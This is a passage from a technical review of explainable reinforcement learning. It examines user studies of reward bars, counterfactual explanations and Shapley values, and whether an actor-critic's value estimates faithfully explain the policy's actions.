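All participants saw a few moments from each agent's behavior, and half also saw reward bars. The moments were chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the Q-value. The bars raised the share of correct answers in both studies, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 in the driving study and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. HIGHLIGHTS without bars helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall.

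The Ms. Pac-Man result is less impressive than its p-values suggest. Septon and colleagues determined what those agents preferred by watching their actions and Q-values over several games, so the bars showed participants some of the information used to set the correct answers. The driving study was a more independent test because its answers followed from the reward settings, but its evidence was weaker. Participants with bars also saw still images, while the others saw videos.

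Bars show what an agent expects to gain but not where its choice leads. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, introduced a method called COViz to show the outcome of the action not taken. It makes a simulated agent take its second-best action once and then follow its usual policy for seven steps. A video shows the real car driving on while a red rectangle moves along the path it would have taken. To choose which moments to show, COViz compares the state values at the ends of the two paths:

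$$\text{importance}(s) = \big|V(s^{\text{fact}}_{k}) - V(s^{\text{foil}}_{k})\big|$$

where $k$ is the number of steps. Amitai and colleagues first tried picking the states with the largest gaps between Q-values, but in those states the driving agents returned to their original path straight after the forced action, and the two videos looked almost identical.

Two Mechanical Turk studies tested COViz on three driving agents. In the first, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types, always ending with the combination of COViz and bars. Participants again judged which of two reward components an agent cared about more.

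| Measure | Summary only | COViz | Bars | COViz and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first study | 31% | 42% | 45% | 64% |
| Correct, second study | not tested | 40% | 48% | 63% |
| Satisfaction out of 7, first study | 5.40 | 4.90 | 5.06 | 5.29 |
| Satisfaction out of 7, second study | not tested | 5.16 | 5.06 | 5.04 |

The combination led to higher scores than either explanation alone in both studies (p < 0.001), and COViz and bars did not differ significantly. The order of presentation could have helped the combination in the second study but not in the first, and scores were almost the same in both.

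Amitai and colleagues say that participants did better with COViz and with bars than they would have by guessing at random. That is true only if participants had more than two answers to choose from, as they did in the study by Septon and colleagues. With two answers, they would have scored 50 per cent by guessing, which is more than they scored with either explanation alone.

### Describing an agent and predicting its next action

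*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested how well people could describe an agent and predict its behavior. The 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and had to attack one of four quadrants each turn. One group saw reward bars. Another saw saliency maps, which brighten the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

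After 14 decisions, participants described in writing how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of four basic concepts. Participants who saw both bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups to isolate the effect of each explanation, participants who saw bars scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was uncertain (p = 0.086).

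One of the scored concepts was that the agent maximizes its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 had seen bars. But the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so some of those 36 may have been repeating the tutorial.

Predictions gave a much less consistent result. Before each of the agent's 14 decisions, participants predicted which object it would attack, and only afterwards saw the action and its explanation. Any benefit therefore had to come from what they had learned at earlier decisions, and accuracy did not improve as the session went on. Which group did best depended on the decision:

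- At four decisions, at least 75 per cent of the group without explanations predicted correctly, so the others had little to gain.
- At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, the agent simply attacked the enemy with the lowest health.
- At one decision, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, and 77 per cent of all participants got it wrong. About two thirds of those who got it right had seen bars.
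- At another, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong.

At every decision, seeing both bars and saliency maps slowed participants by more than the sum of the delays from each alone. Participants who saw both accounted for 63 per cent of the cases where someone ran out of time. But they also gave the best descriptions of the agent, so an explanation can help people understand an agent in general without helping them predict a particular move.

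Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, had participants use a decision tree describing an agent's whole policy to predict where it would move next in a maze. A complete tree gave an action for every case, while a contrastive tree gave one only where the agent acted differently from a player called Alice and otherwise marked its action as the same as hers. Participants had memorized Alice's rule, which was to go up in the lower half of the maze, down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked.

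Of 87 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 51 passed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are comfortable reading decision trees. Each of the 51 answered four questions with complete trees and four with contrastive ones. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier | Correct: complete | Correct: contrastive |
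|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference (p = 0.052) | Complete (p = 0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete (p = 0.004) | Complete (p = 0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference (p = 0.68) | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete (p = 0.00007) | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |

The main text gives the last p-value for speed as 0.007, but the appendix gives 0.00007, which fits the reported test statistic. No difference in accuracy was significant, so complete trees were never significantly worse, even when they were twice as large. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort.

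This is evidence against one kind of contrast, but it has little bearing on reward difference explanations (RDXs). The trees described what the agent does without giving values or reasons, and the policies were randomly generated rules, not learned ones. An RDX also doesn't require readers to memorize another policy, since it shows the difference between two actions directly. The study does show that leaving out what two policies share saves readers no effort if they then have to recall it.

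### Finding a defective agent

Counterfactual states have helped people find a flaw they couldn't see by watching an agent play. The older image method searches for a code that makes the desired action more probable. To test it, its developers trained two Space Invaders agents with almost equal scores, one of which had no information about the position of its own ship. Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was malfunctioning. They then studied ten counterfactual states for each agent and answered again. Half saw generated screens, and the other half saw the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently.

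| Result | Generated screens: before | Generated screens: after | Recorded frames: before | Recorded frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Also named the flaw | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

Guessing would identify both the agent and the flaw 12.5 per cent of the time, so the recorded frames were hardly better than chance. The generated screens helped because they never moved the flawed agent's ship. The recorded frames often moved it, and they also changed many other things, such as the number of enemies.

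The researchers report that both kinds of counterfactual significantly helped people find the flawed agent (p = 0.0011 for generated screens and p = 0.0009 for recorded frames). This can't be right for the recorded frames, because fewer people chose correctly after seeing them. The reported p-value matches a test that compares all three possible answers with their earlier frequencies, and it is small mainly because "can't tell" rose from two answers to seven. The researchers' separate test of the fall in correct answers was not significant (p = 0.14). The recorded-frames group also makes the improvement with generated screens more convincing. Both groups answered the same questions and saw a summary of their own answers before the final choice, so this procedure alone doesn't explain the improvement.

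Participants in the GANterfactual-RL study had a harder task, with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that all worked but pursued different goals. They looked at five states for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy, earning up to one point per agent. The average total score was 0.80 for 30 people without explanations, 1.18 for 28 people with the older method and 1.65 for 23 people with GANterfactual-RL. The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than those without explanations (p = 0.001) and those with the older method (p = 0.038).

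Each group started with 30 people, but the researchers removed anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals. This rule could not apply to the group without counterfactuals, so the counterfactual groups may have had more attentive participants. That may explain some of the difference from the group without explanations, though it is less likely to explain the difference between the two methods.

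The same participants also chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, first to score as many points as possible and then to survive as long as possible. Neither method improved these choices, even though participants understood the agents better. The researchers point out that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, an aggressive agent can earn more points by eating ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

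### What people prefer and what helps them

van der Waa and colleagues measured only preference. They showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a grid with traps and a monster, and asked which one helped them more to understand its behavior. Some examples covered the next action and others the whole policy, and some listed every consequence while others listed only the differences from a foil. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the policy and gave plenty of information. The researchers report no significance tests, and they note that the next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial.

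The combined explanation in the COViz experiments was also so effective because it gave plenty of information, but participants didn't like it. Of the 49 people who saw all three types of explanation, 28 ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, although it gave them the most correct answers. One called it "too confusing for me". In the other study by Amitai and colleagues, people who saw only a summary of the agent's behavior had the lowest score and the highest average satisfaction, although the satisfaction differences were not significant.

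Ratings did not match performance in other experiments either. In the driving study by Septon and colleagues, bars improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction. In the GANterfactual-RL experiment, people without explanations were significantly more satisfied than those with the older method (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5, p = 0.004), even though they understood the agents less well. The researchers had also predicted that GANterfactual-RL would satisfy people more than no explanation, but the test gave p = 0.996, so the difference was strongly in the opposite direction. Several participants complained about visual errors in the generated screens.

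Looking realistic doesn't make a counterfactual useful, however. In a separate study of the older method, people rated the realism of Space Invaders images from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97, generated screens 4.00, and screens from a cut-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated screens was not significant, but it was almost a full point, so the result is weak evidence that they looked equally real. In the search for the flawed agent, the generated screens were far more useful than the recorded frames, even though they were less realistic.

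Preference and satisfaction still matter, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting ratings alongside objective scores to see whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is confident but wrong about an agent may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation.

### Good answers from false explanations

A high score on any of these tasks doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Consider the delivery robot from earlier, which recharges when the number of waiting parcels is more than twice the hours of charge left. Suppose a study tells participants that the robot recharges whenever it has less than an hour of charge. If two parcels are waiting in every test question, this false rule always gives the right answer. It is also easier to apply than the true rule, so people in a hurry might predict the robot's behavior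 better with it. The error would show up only in a question with a different number of parcels. With six waiting, for example, the robot recharges when it has less than three hours of charge.

The generated screens helped 90 per cent of participants identify the flawed Space Invaders agent. But in the later test of the older method's validity, the agent took the desired action on only 17 per cent of such screens, so most of the captions were probably false. Participants still found the flaw because they only had to notice that the ship never moved.

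Septon and colleagues trained their driving and Ms. Pac-Man agents with HRA's rule, so the bars can show rewards that no single policy could collect. The bars still show why the agent chose an action, and participants could read its priorities from them. But participants did not have to estimate how much reward the agent would actually receive, and bars of this kind are most likely to mislead people about that amount.

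In the strategy game, people could understand the estimates correctly and still be misled about the agent's behavior. The agent learned with SARSA, so its values included the penalty for accidentally attacking friends while exploring. After training, it appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no alternative, but the bars often showed a large expected loss from damage to friends when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. They had found a real error in the agent's estimates, but anyone who read the bars as a forecast would have expected the trained agent to attack friends when it had no reason to.

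## Whether explaining the critic explains the policy

Reward bars show value estimates, and people usually read them as reasons for an action. That reading is safe only if the estimates influenced the action. The agent may have used them to choose the action directly, or they may have been used to train the actor that chose it. If an engineer fitted them to the finished policy, they had no influence on the action.

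### When the estimates choose the action

A greedy agent adds up its component values and takes the action with the highest sum, so the bars are terms in the calculation that produced the action. If an engineer deletes the crash values in the racing game, the agent drives straight instead of swerving, because driving straight has a progress value of 11 and swerving has 9. Deleting them has this effect even if the crash estimates are very inaccurate.

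The bars don't explain the estimates. The network may have estimated the crash value of driving straight on as −6 because of the obstacle, or because of a shadow that often lies beside obstacles. Lu and colleagues found a case like this in Gopher, where the value for filling holes depended on the scoreboard. Explaining the −6 requires a second explanation that connects the network's output to its inputs.

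### The link in soft actor-critic

In soft actor-critic, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues decomposed, the actor chooses alone but the critic's values still predict its probabilities. In each state, training pushes the actor to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The second term is the bonus for randomness, and $\alpha$, the temperature, sets its size. Suppose the actor moves a tiny amount of probability from action $a_2$ to action $a_1$. Per unit of probability, the first term rises by $Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$ and the bonus falls by $\alpha[\log \pi(a_1 \mid s) - \log \pi(a_2 \mid s)]$. At the optimum no such move brings a gain, so the two amounts are equal:

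$$\log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi(a_2 \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)}{\alpha}$$

The critic values swerving 3 points above driving straight on. The actor should therefore be $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely to swerve at a temperature of 1, and 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 3. Anyone with access to the actor can check this by reading its action probabilities. If it is only 1.5 times as likely to swerve, the critic overstates the actor's preference, and the bars show a stronger reason to swerve than the actor acts on.

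Because the bars sum to the difference in Q-values, the formula implies that at a temperature of 1 each bar multiplies the odds of swerving by $e$ to the power of its value. The progress bar of −2 multiplies the odds by 0.14 and the crash bar of +5 multiplies them by 148, so together they multiply the odds by about 20. The Q-values in soft actor-critic also include the bonuses for randomness at later steps, so a complete list of bars needs one for those bonuses.

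The relation holds only at the optimum, and a real actor may not have reached it. In the throttle example, the critic's estimate for a setting of 1 is 1.25 higher than its estimate for the actor's choice of 0.5. At a temperature of 1, an optimal actor would be 3.5 times as likely to choose a setting near 1 as one near 0.5. An actor whose most likely setting is 0.5 either hasn't finished learning or can't represent the distribution that the critic's estimates imply.

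The second problem is common with continuous actions, where the actor usually samples from a bell-shaped distribution with a single peak. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and steering left and steering right are equally good. The distribution given by the formula has two peaks, one on each side. A single-peaked actor can fit only one of them and may steer left almost every time. Every bar comparing left with right could then be zero, and the choice would result from the shape of the actor's distribution and chance during training.

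### A critic with one value per state

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Its critic usually estimates only the state value, so it has no separate values for swerving and driving straight, and its output can't be used to predict the odds that the policy chooses one over the other. With a simulator, one could estimate each action's value from the reward and the critic's value for the next state. Even then, a difference of 3 between two actions' values would not imply any particular odds, because PPO's action probabilities also depend on how long the actor has been training.

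A PPO critic can also be badly wrong without changing what the actor learns on average. Suppose the actor swerves half the time, and the return is 8 for swerving and 5 for driving straight. The algorithm subtracts the critic's state value from each return and adjusts the actor in proportion to the result. If the actor's only parameter is the log-odds of swerving, the adjustments are as follows.

| Critic's state value | Advantage of swerving | Advantage of straight on | Push towards swerving, after a swerve | Push towards swerving, after straight on | Average push |
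|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (correct) | +1.5 | −1.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 100 | −92 | −95 | −46 | +47.5 | +0.75 |

The critic's error is the same for both actions, so it doesn't change the average policy update and only makes learning much noisier. Even a perfect explanation of why the critic outputs 100 would not explain why the agent learned to swerve in this example. The example uses complete returns, whereas PPO usually relies partly on the critic's values for later states, and errors in those values can bias the actor's updates.

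Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* that the critics of PPO and a related method fitted their training targets well but not the true values. These critics still made the actor's updates less noisy, though by much less than the true values would have. A critic like this can be good enough for training but too inaccurate to explain the policy.

The final critic may also differ from the earlier versions that trained the actor. Suppose an early critic overestimated the danger of the right-hand lane, and the actor all but stopped using it. If the critic later corrects its estimate, the actor may still avoid the lane, because it seldom tries it and so seldom receives the updates that would make it use the lane more. Bars from the final critic would show no reason to avoid the lane, because the estimates that caused the avoidance have been overwritten.

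An engineer can recover some of that history from training records. Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a method that scores each record by how far it pushed a PPO policy towards a given action. Each record includes the critic's state value and the advantage calculated from it, so the engineer could find the records that made the actor less likely to choose the right-hand lane and check whether their advantages were wrong. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL* that the scores cover only one round of updates, so they miss any effect that a changed policy has on the data it collects later.

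### A rule that never received a reward

A critic fitted to a finished policy may have nothing to do with how the policy came about. Suppose a programmer writes the rule "always go down" for the corridor. With the usual reward at the bottom exit, a critic fitted to this rule gives 0.90 for going down from the middle square and 0.73 for going up. The program goes down because the programmer wrote that rule, but someone reading these values could easily report that it goes down because the reward arrives sooner.

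If an engineer moves the reward to the top exit and fits a new critic to the same rule, going up from the upper square is worth 1 and going down is worth 0, because the rule never turns back. The program still goes down. Both critics correctly predict the reward that would follow each action, but the first gave the higher value to the action the rule takes only because the reward was at the bottom. The programmer's rule explains why the program goes down in both cases, whereas each critic explains only a prediction, in the sense used in the first section.

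### Features that affect the value and not the action

The same gap appears when researchers ask which features of the state matter. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, examined what happens when one applies Shapley values to a value function. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. With only the features in a set $C$ known, they take the output to be the average over the states that fit:

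$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\,Q(s',a)$$

Here $s_C$ is the known part of the state, and $p$ reflects how often the agent visits each state.

Their first example is a grid with two lower squares, two upper squares and a goal above them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. Going north is the best action everywhere, and with no discounting it is worth 8 in each lower square and 9 in each upper one. The agent visits all four squares equally often, so the average value is 8.5 when neither the row nor the column is known. For the lower left square, learning the row lowers the average by 0.5, whether it is learned before or after the column, and learning the column never changes the average. The row's Shapley value is therefore −0.5 and the column's is zero.

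That correctly explains the estimate, since the agent is further from the goal in the lower row. But the agent would go north whatever it knew about its position, so the row contributes nothing to the action or the return.

A feature can also determine the agent's action without affecting the value estimate. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, and every state it reaches has a value of zero. Beechey and colleagues examine a position where the agent must block a line of two. The opponent's two marks determine the agent's move, but every square has a Shapley value of zero because no square changes the predicted result.

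Applying Shapley values to the policy explains the action more directly but can mislead people about what the action achieves. In the extended version of their work, Beechey and colleagues calculated all three kinds of explanation for the self-driving car that follows the arrows on signs and ignores the distances. The car starts at a sign with a right arrow and "10 miles", then reaches one with a left arrow and "2 miles".

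| Junction | What the numbers explain | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| First | Return | 0 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second | Return | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | +0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the arrow makes the right turn more likely, leaves the actual return unchanged and lowers the predicted return. Someone who used the drop in predicted return to explain the turn would wrongly conclude that the arrow makes the turn less likely.

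The table is flawed too, because it gives the distance half the credit for each turn even though the car ignores it. This happens because the method fills in hidden features from the states the car usually visits, and on this route "10 miles" is enough to identify the first junction. If we assume instead that the car tosses a coin when it can't see the arrow, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets nothing, which is more faithful to how the car works. Beechey and colleagues discuss a general method that gives unused features no credit, but it can run the policy on combinations of features that never occur.

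To explain the return, Beechey and colleagues propose hiding features from the agent itself. In the state being explained, the agent acts on only the features in $C$, using action probabilities averaged over the states that match them. It acts normally everywhere else, and $v(C)$ is the return it then receives. In the grid both features get zero, and in noughts and crosses the opponent's two marks get the most credit. In a second grid, the best action is east in one corner and north everywhere else. The row gets a negative contribution in the square beside that corner, because knowing the row without the column makes the agent more likely to go east by mistake.

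A useful feature can affect an agent's predicted value and its actions very differently, as in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent first guesses AA. It learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. In Beechey and colleagues' analysis, this clue makes the agent's next guess more likely and raises its return, but has a large negative effect on the *predicted* return. A clue of zero would have been better for the agent because it would have left only BB.

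These numbers are easy to misread. In the extended version, Beechey and colleagues report that they accidentally swapped the contributions of the taxi's two coordinates in their earlier paper. They had explained the swapped numbers with a plausible story about the taxi attempting pickups in the wrong place.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately use the critic's attributions to shape the policy. During training, they compute Shapley values for a state-value critic and convert them into weights that set how much each feature counts in the actor's measure of similarity between states. The critic learns faster than the actor, so the weights stay fairly stable while the policy changes. Li and colleagues also say that the attributions explain the learned policy, but this doesn't follow from their effect on it.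 In the four-square grid, the row would receive weight because it predicts the return, even though the best action would still be north in both rows.

### Critics that are wrong, unstable or better informed

Learning from the maximum of several value estimates tends to make estimates too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. Q-learning uses this maximum in its next target, which spreads the error to other states. An error shared by both actions cancels out of the bars, but the chosen action is more likely than its rivals to have an inflated estimate. The bars therefore tend to overstate the advantage of the agent's choice. If the agent is greedy, this bias matters only to readers who treat the bars as a forecast.

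The agent also has less data about the foil, because it rarely takes the actions it rejects. The large errors that Ruggeri and colleagues found for unchosen actions in the taxi task are consistent with this.

Estimates also change quickly during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that in standard agents, such as deep Q-networks playing Atari games, a handful of updates could change the greedy action in a large share of states. When two actions are nearly tied, a small change to the network can reverse their ranking. An explanation computed from a copy of the network saved a few updates later may therefore justify a different action from the one the agent took. To explain decisions made during training, an engineer has to save the network that made them. After training the network no longer changes, but the churn suggests that many final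 choices between near-equal actions depend on when training stopped.

Some critics also receive information that the actor doesn't. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained robots in a simulator with a critic that received the full state and an actor that received only camera images. This makes learning easier, and the robot doesn't need the full state outside the simulator because it no longer uses the critic. However, the critic's value estimates can depend on information the actor never received, so explaining them is a poor way to explain why the actor chose its actions.

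Suppose a racing car reaches a blind bend that hides an obstacle on one lap in five. Slowing down loses 2 points of progress but avoids an expected crash penalty of 20 points if the obstacle is there. The critic's input includes whether the obstacle is there.

| Lap | Progress bar for slowing | Crash bar for slowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (one in five) | −2 | +20 | +18 |
| Clear (four in five) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
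| Average | −2 | +4 | +2 |

The actor can't distinguish the laps, so its best policy is to slow down every time. On four laps out of five, the critic's bars would show that not slowing was better. On the fifth, they would attribute the slowing to an obstacle the actor couldn't see. The averages in the last row explain the policy correctly, but they require averaging the critic's values over everything hidden from the actor.

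### Checking values against values

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their influence predictors, the models that estimate how strongly each source of reward affects a route. The result looked better in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where their agent gathered materials and made tools to reach a diamond. They trained 15 predictors, added up the values of those for positive rewards, subtracted the values of those for negative rewards, and compared the total $\hat y$ with the agent's state value $y$. Their error measure was the root mean square of the relative gap, $(\hat y - y)/y$, over the states.

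Over nine runs by one agent on one map, from different starting points, the error averaged 3.13 per cent. Alabdulkarim and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictors closely match the agent's policy. But the error compares two values, and the agent, trained with PPO, doesn't choose its actions by looking up values.

A small error in values can also reverse a choice. If one move leads to a state worth 40 and another to a state worth 39.5, predictors that gave 39 and 40 would be off by less than 3 per cent and would rank the wrong move higher. The diamond is worth 50 points in this game, and every other achievement is worth at most 1, so close to the diamond an error of 3 per cent is larger than the reward for making a pickaxe. An explanation that names coal or zombies depends on the individual predictors, and checking the total can't confirm those, because a wrong split of the reward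 can still have the right sum.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues did compare the predictors with actions in their other environment, a small grid with a goal and dangerous objects. Picking the action with the highest positive influence minus negative influence matched the agent's choice 72 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained on the influences matched it 76 per cent of the time. In states where at least one influence was above 0.1, which covered at least a fifth of the grid, the first method matched 83 per cent of the time, and agreement rose above 90 per cent at higher thresholds.

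This test is more relevant, and its results are much less impressive than an error of 3 per cent. They would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a baseline that always predicts the agent's most common action. The test also doesn't check the sentences that users read, which compare average influences along two routes. Checking a sentence such as "going up feels safer" would require replacing the dangerous object with a harmless one and seeing whether the agent changes its route.

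The sentences helped people predict the agent. In a study of 81 people, 86 per cent of those who read them correctly predicted its direction in both scored episodes, compared with 55 per cent of those given no explanation. Of those who saw average Q-values for the two routes, 67 per cent got both right, which was not significantly worse than the result for those who read the sentences. But an explanation can help people predict an agent without being faithful, as with the false rule about the delivery robot.

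### Patterns that no single action shows

Rachum and colleagues argue that explaining actions one at a time can miss what needs explaining. They imagine a music service with millions of songs that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10 per cent of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so explaining any one choice would not reveal the problem, which is how often the service plays it.

They define a behaviour as something one can measure on the whole policy. A behaviour measure $m(\pi)$ takes a policy and returns a number that is higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. A typical measure averages the probability of an action over a fixed set $D$ of situations:

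$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\big[\pi(a \mid o)\big]$$

For a driving agent, $D$ might contain situations where the car is close behind another, and the measure might be the probability of *not* slowing down. A contrast between two actions becomes $\pi(a_1 \mid o) - \pi(a_2 \mid o)$. All these quantities come from the action probabilities alone, without a reward, a simulation or a critic.

Reward bars can still help, because one can average them over the same set of situations. If the music service used soft actor-critic, the link derived above would also give the Q-value lead to expect. Suppose the service has a million songs, gives this one a probability of 10 per cent on every request and spreads the rest evenly. The song is then about 111,000 times as likely as any other, so at a temperature of 1 its Q-value should lead by 11.6. If the critic shows a lead of that size, the bars show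 which component it comes from; otherwise, the problem is in the actor or its training.

Rachum and colleagues don't implement an explanation method, so the benefit is unproven. As an example, they trained a PPO agent to drive on a simulated highway. The reward at each step is up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right, minus 1 for a collision. In the first four million steps, the agent learned to avoid collisions by driving slowly in the right-hand lane, and the survival measure rose from 0.04 to 0.85. After that, it sped up and crashed more often. Rachum and colleagues say that the extra reward for speed outweighed the loss from collisions. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

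Their measure of this behaviour averages the probability of a dangerous action over six hand-picked situations, each of which ended in a collision within two steps. A different six might give a different number. They also warn that a policy may act arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, so a measure built from one agent's crashes may provide little information about another agent.

### Tests that would settle a case

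The easiest test is to compare the critic's best action with the actor's across many states. One should report agreement separately for close and clear decisions, since disagreement about a near-tie matters little, and compare it with the agreement from always choosing the most common action. For soft actor-critic, a stricter test compares the actor's odds with the predicted odds. When an actor outputs a single continuous action, the slope of the critic's total value should be zero at that action. In the throttle example, the slope at 0.5 is $4 - 2 \times 0.5 = 3$, so the critic's gradient would still push the actor towards more throttle.

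Poor agreement between the actor and the critic is strong evidence that the bars don't explain the actor, unless the critic has privileged information. Good agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because the handwritten rule in the corridor agrees perfectly with a critic that played no part in producing it.

Retraining is a more direct test of what causes the agent's behaviour. If the crash bar indicates that the car swerves to avoid crashes, an engineer can remove the crash penalty, train new agents and see whether they still swerve. Agents trained on the same reward will also differ from one another, so the comparison needs several runs with the penalty and several without. The engineer can then compare, for example, the two groups' average probability of swerving over a fixed set of near-obstacle states. In the highway example, retraining with a larger collision penalty would test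 Rachum and colleagues' account of why the agent sped up.

Retraining can also give ambiguous results. If the car still swerves without the crash penalty, that penalty could still have been the main reason the original agent swerved. Another component may have taken over, since hitting an obstacle also stops progress. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, so MacGlashan and colleagues replaced it with a single small step of improvement. But they effectively ran the full test once, when they lowered the weight of the falling penalty and the robot got moving sooner, as the influence plots had suggested.

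A third approach changes the state and compares how the critic and the actor respond. Suppose an engineer moves the obstacle closer in small steps, and the critic starts to rate swerving highest at 30 metres, but the actor starts to swerve only at 12 metres. Between those distances, the bars explain an action that the actor doesn't take. Within 12 metres the two agree, but the gap shows that the actor switches at a different threshold. If both had switched at 30 metres, for obstacles of several shapes and in several places, the bars would be a credible account of the actor's choice.

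An engineer could run this test on existing counterfactual methods with little extra work, by passing each of Olson and colleagues' generated screens to the value network as well as the policy network. Some agreement is likely, because a change to the 256 numbers that the two networks share can affect both outputs without either influencing the other. The informative cases are those where only one output changes.

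### What the bars are good for anyway

An engineer debugging an agent often needs to understand the critic even if it doesn't explain the current action. During training, the critic helps decide what the actor learns next, so an error in the critic is worth fixing whether or not it caused that action. MacGlashan and colleagues traced the flat value of landing to a missing input without having to claim that this error had caused a particular movement of the lander.

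This defence has limits, because a fault in the critic may not have harmed the policy. For example, correcting the sign of the crash value didn't make the lander land better. One reason, shown in the PPO example, is that an error that is the same for every action has no effect on the average update.

The critic can also help researchers decide what to test in the policy. Rupprecht and colleagues generated states that led them to test their driving agent among careless pedestrians. Those states were evidence only about the agent's value estimates, and the actor might still have braked for people, but the test showed that it didn't.
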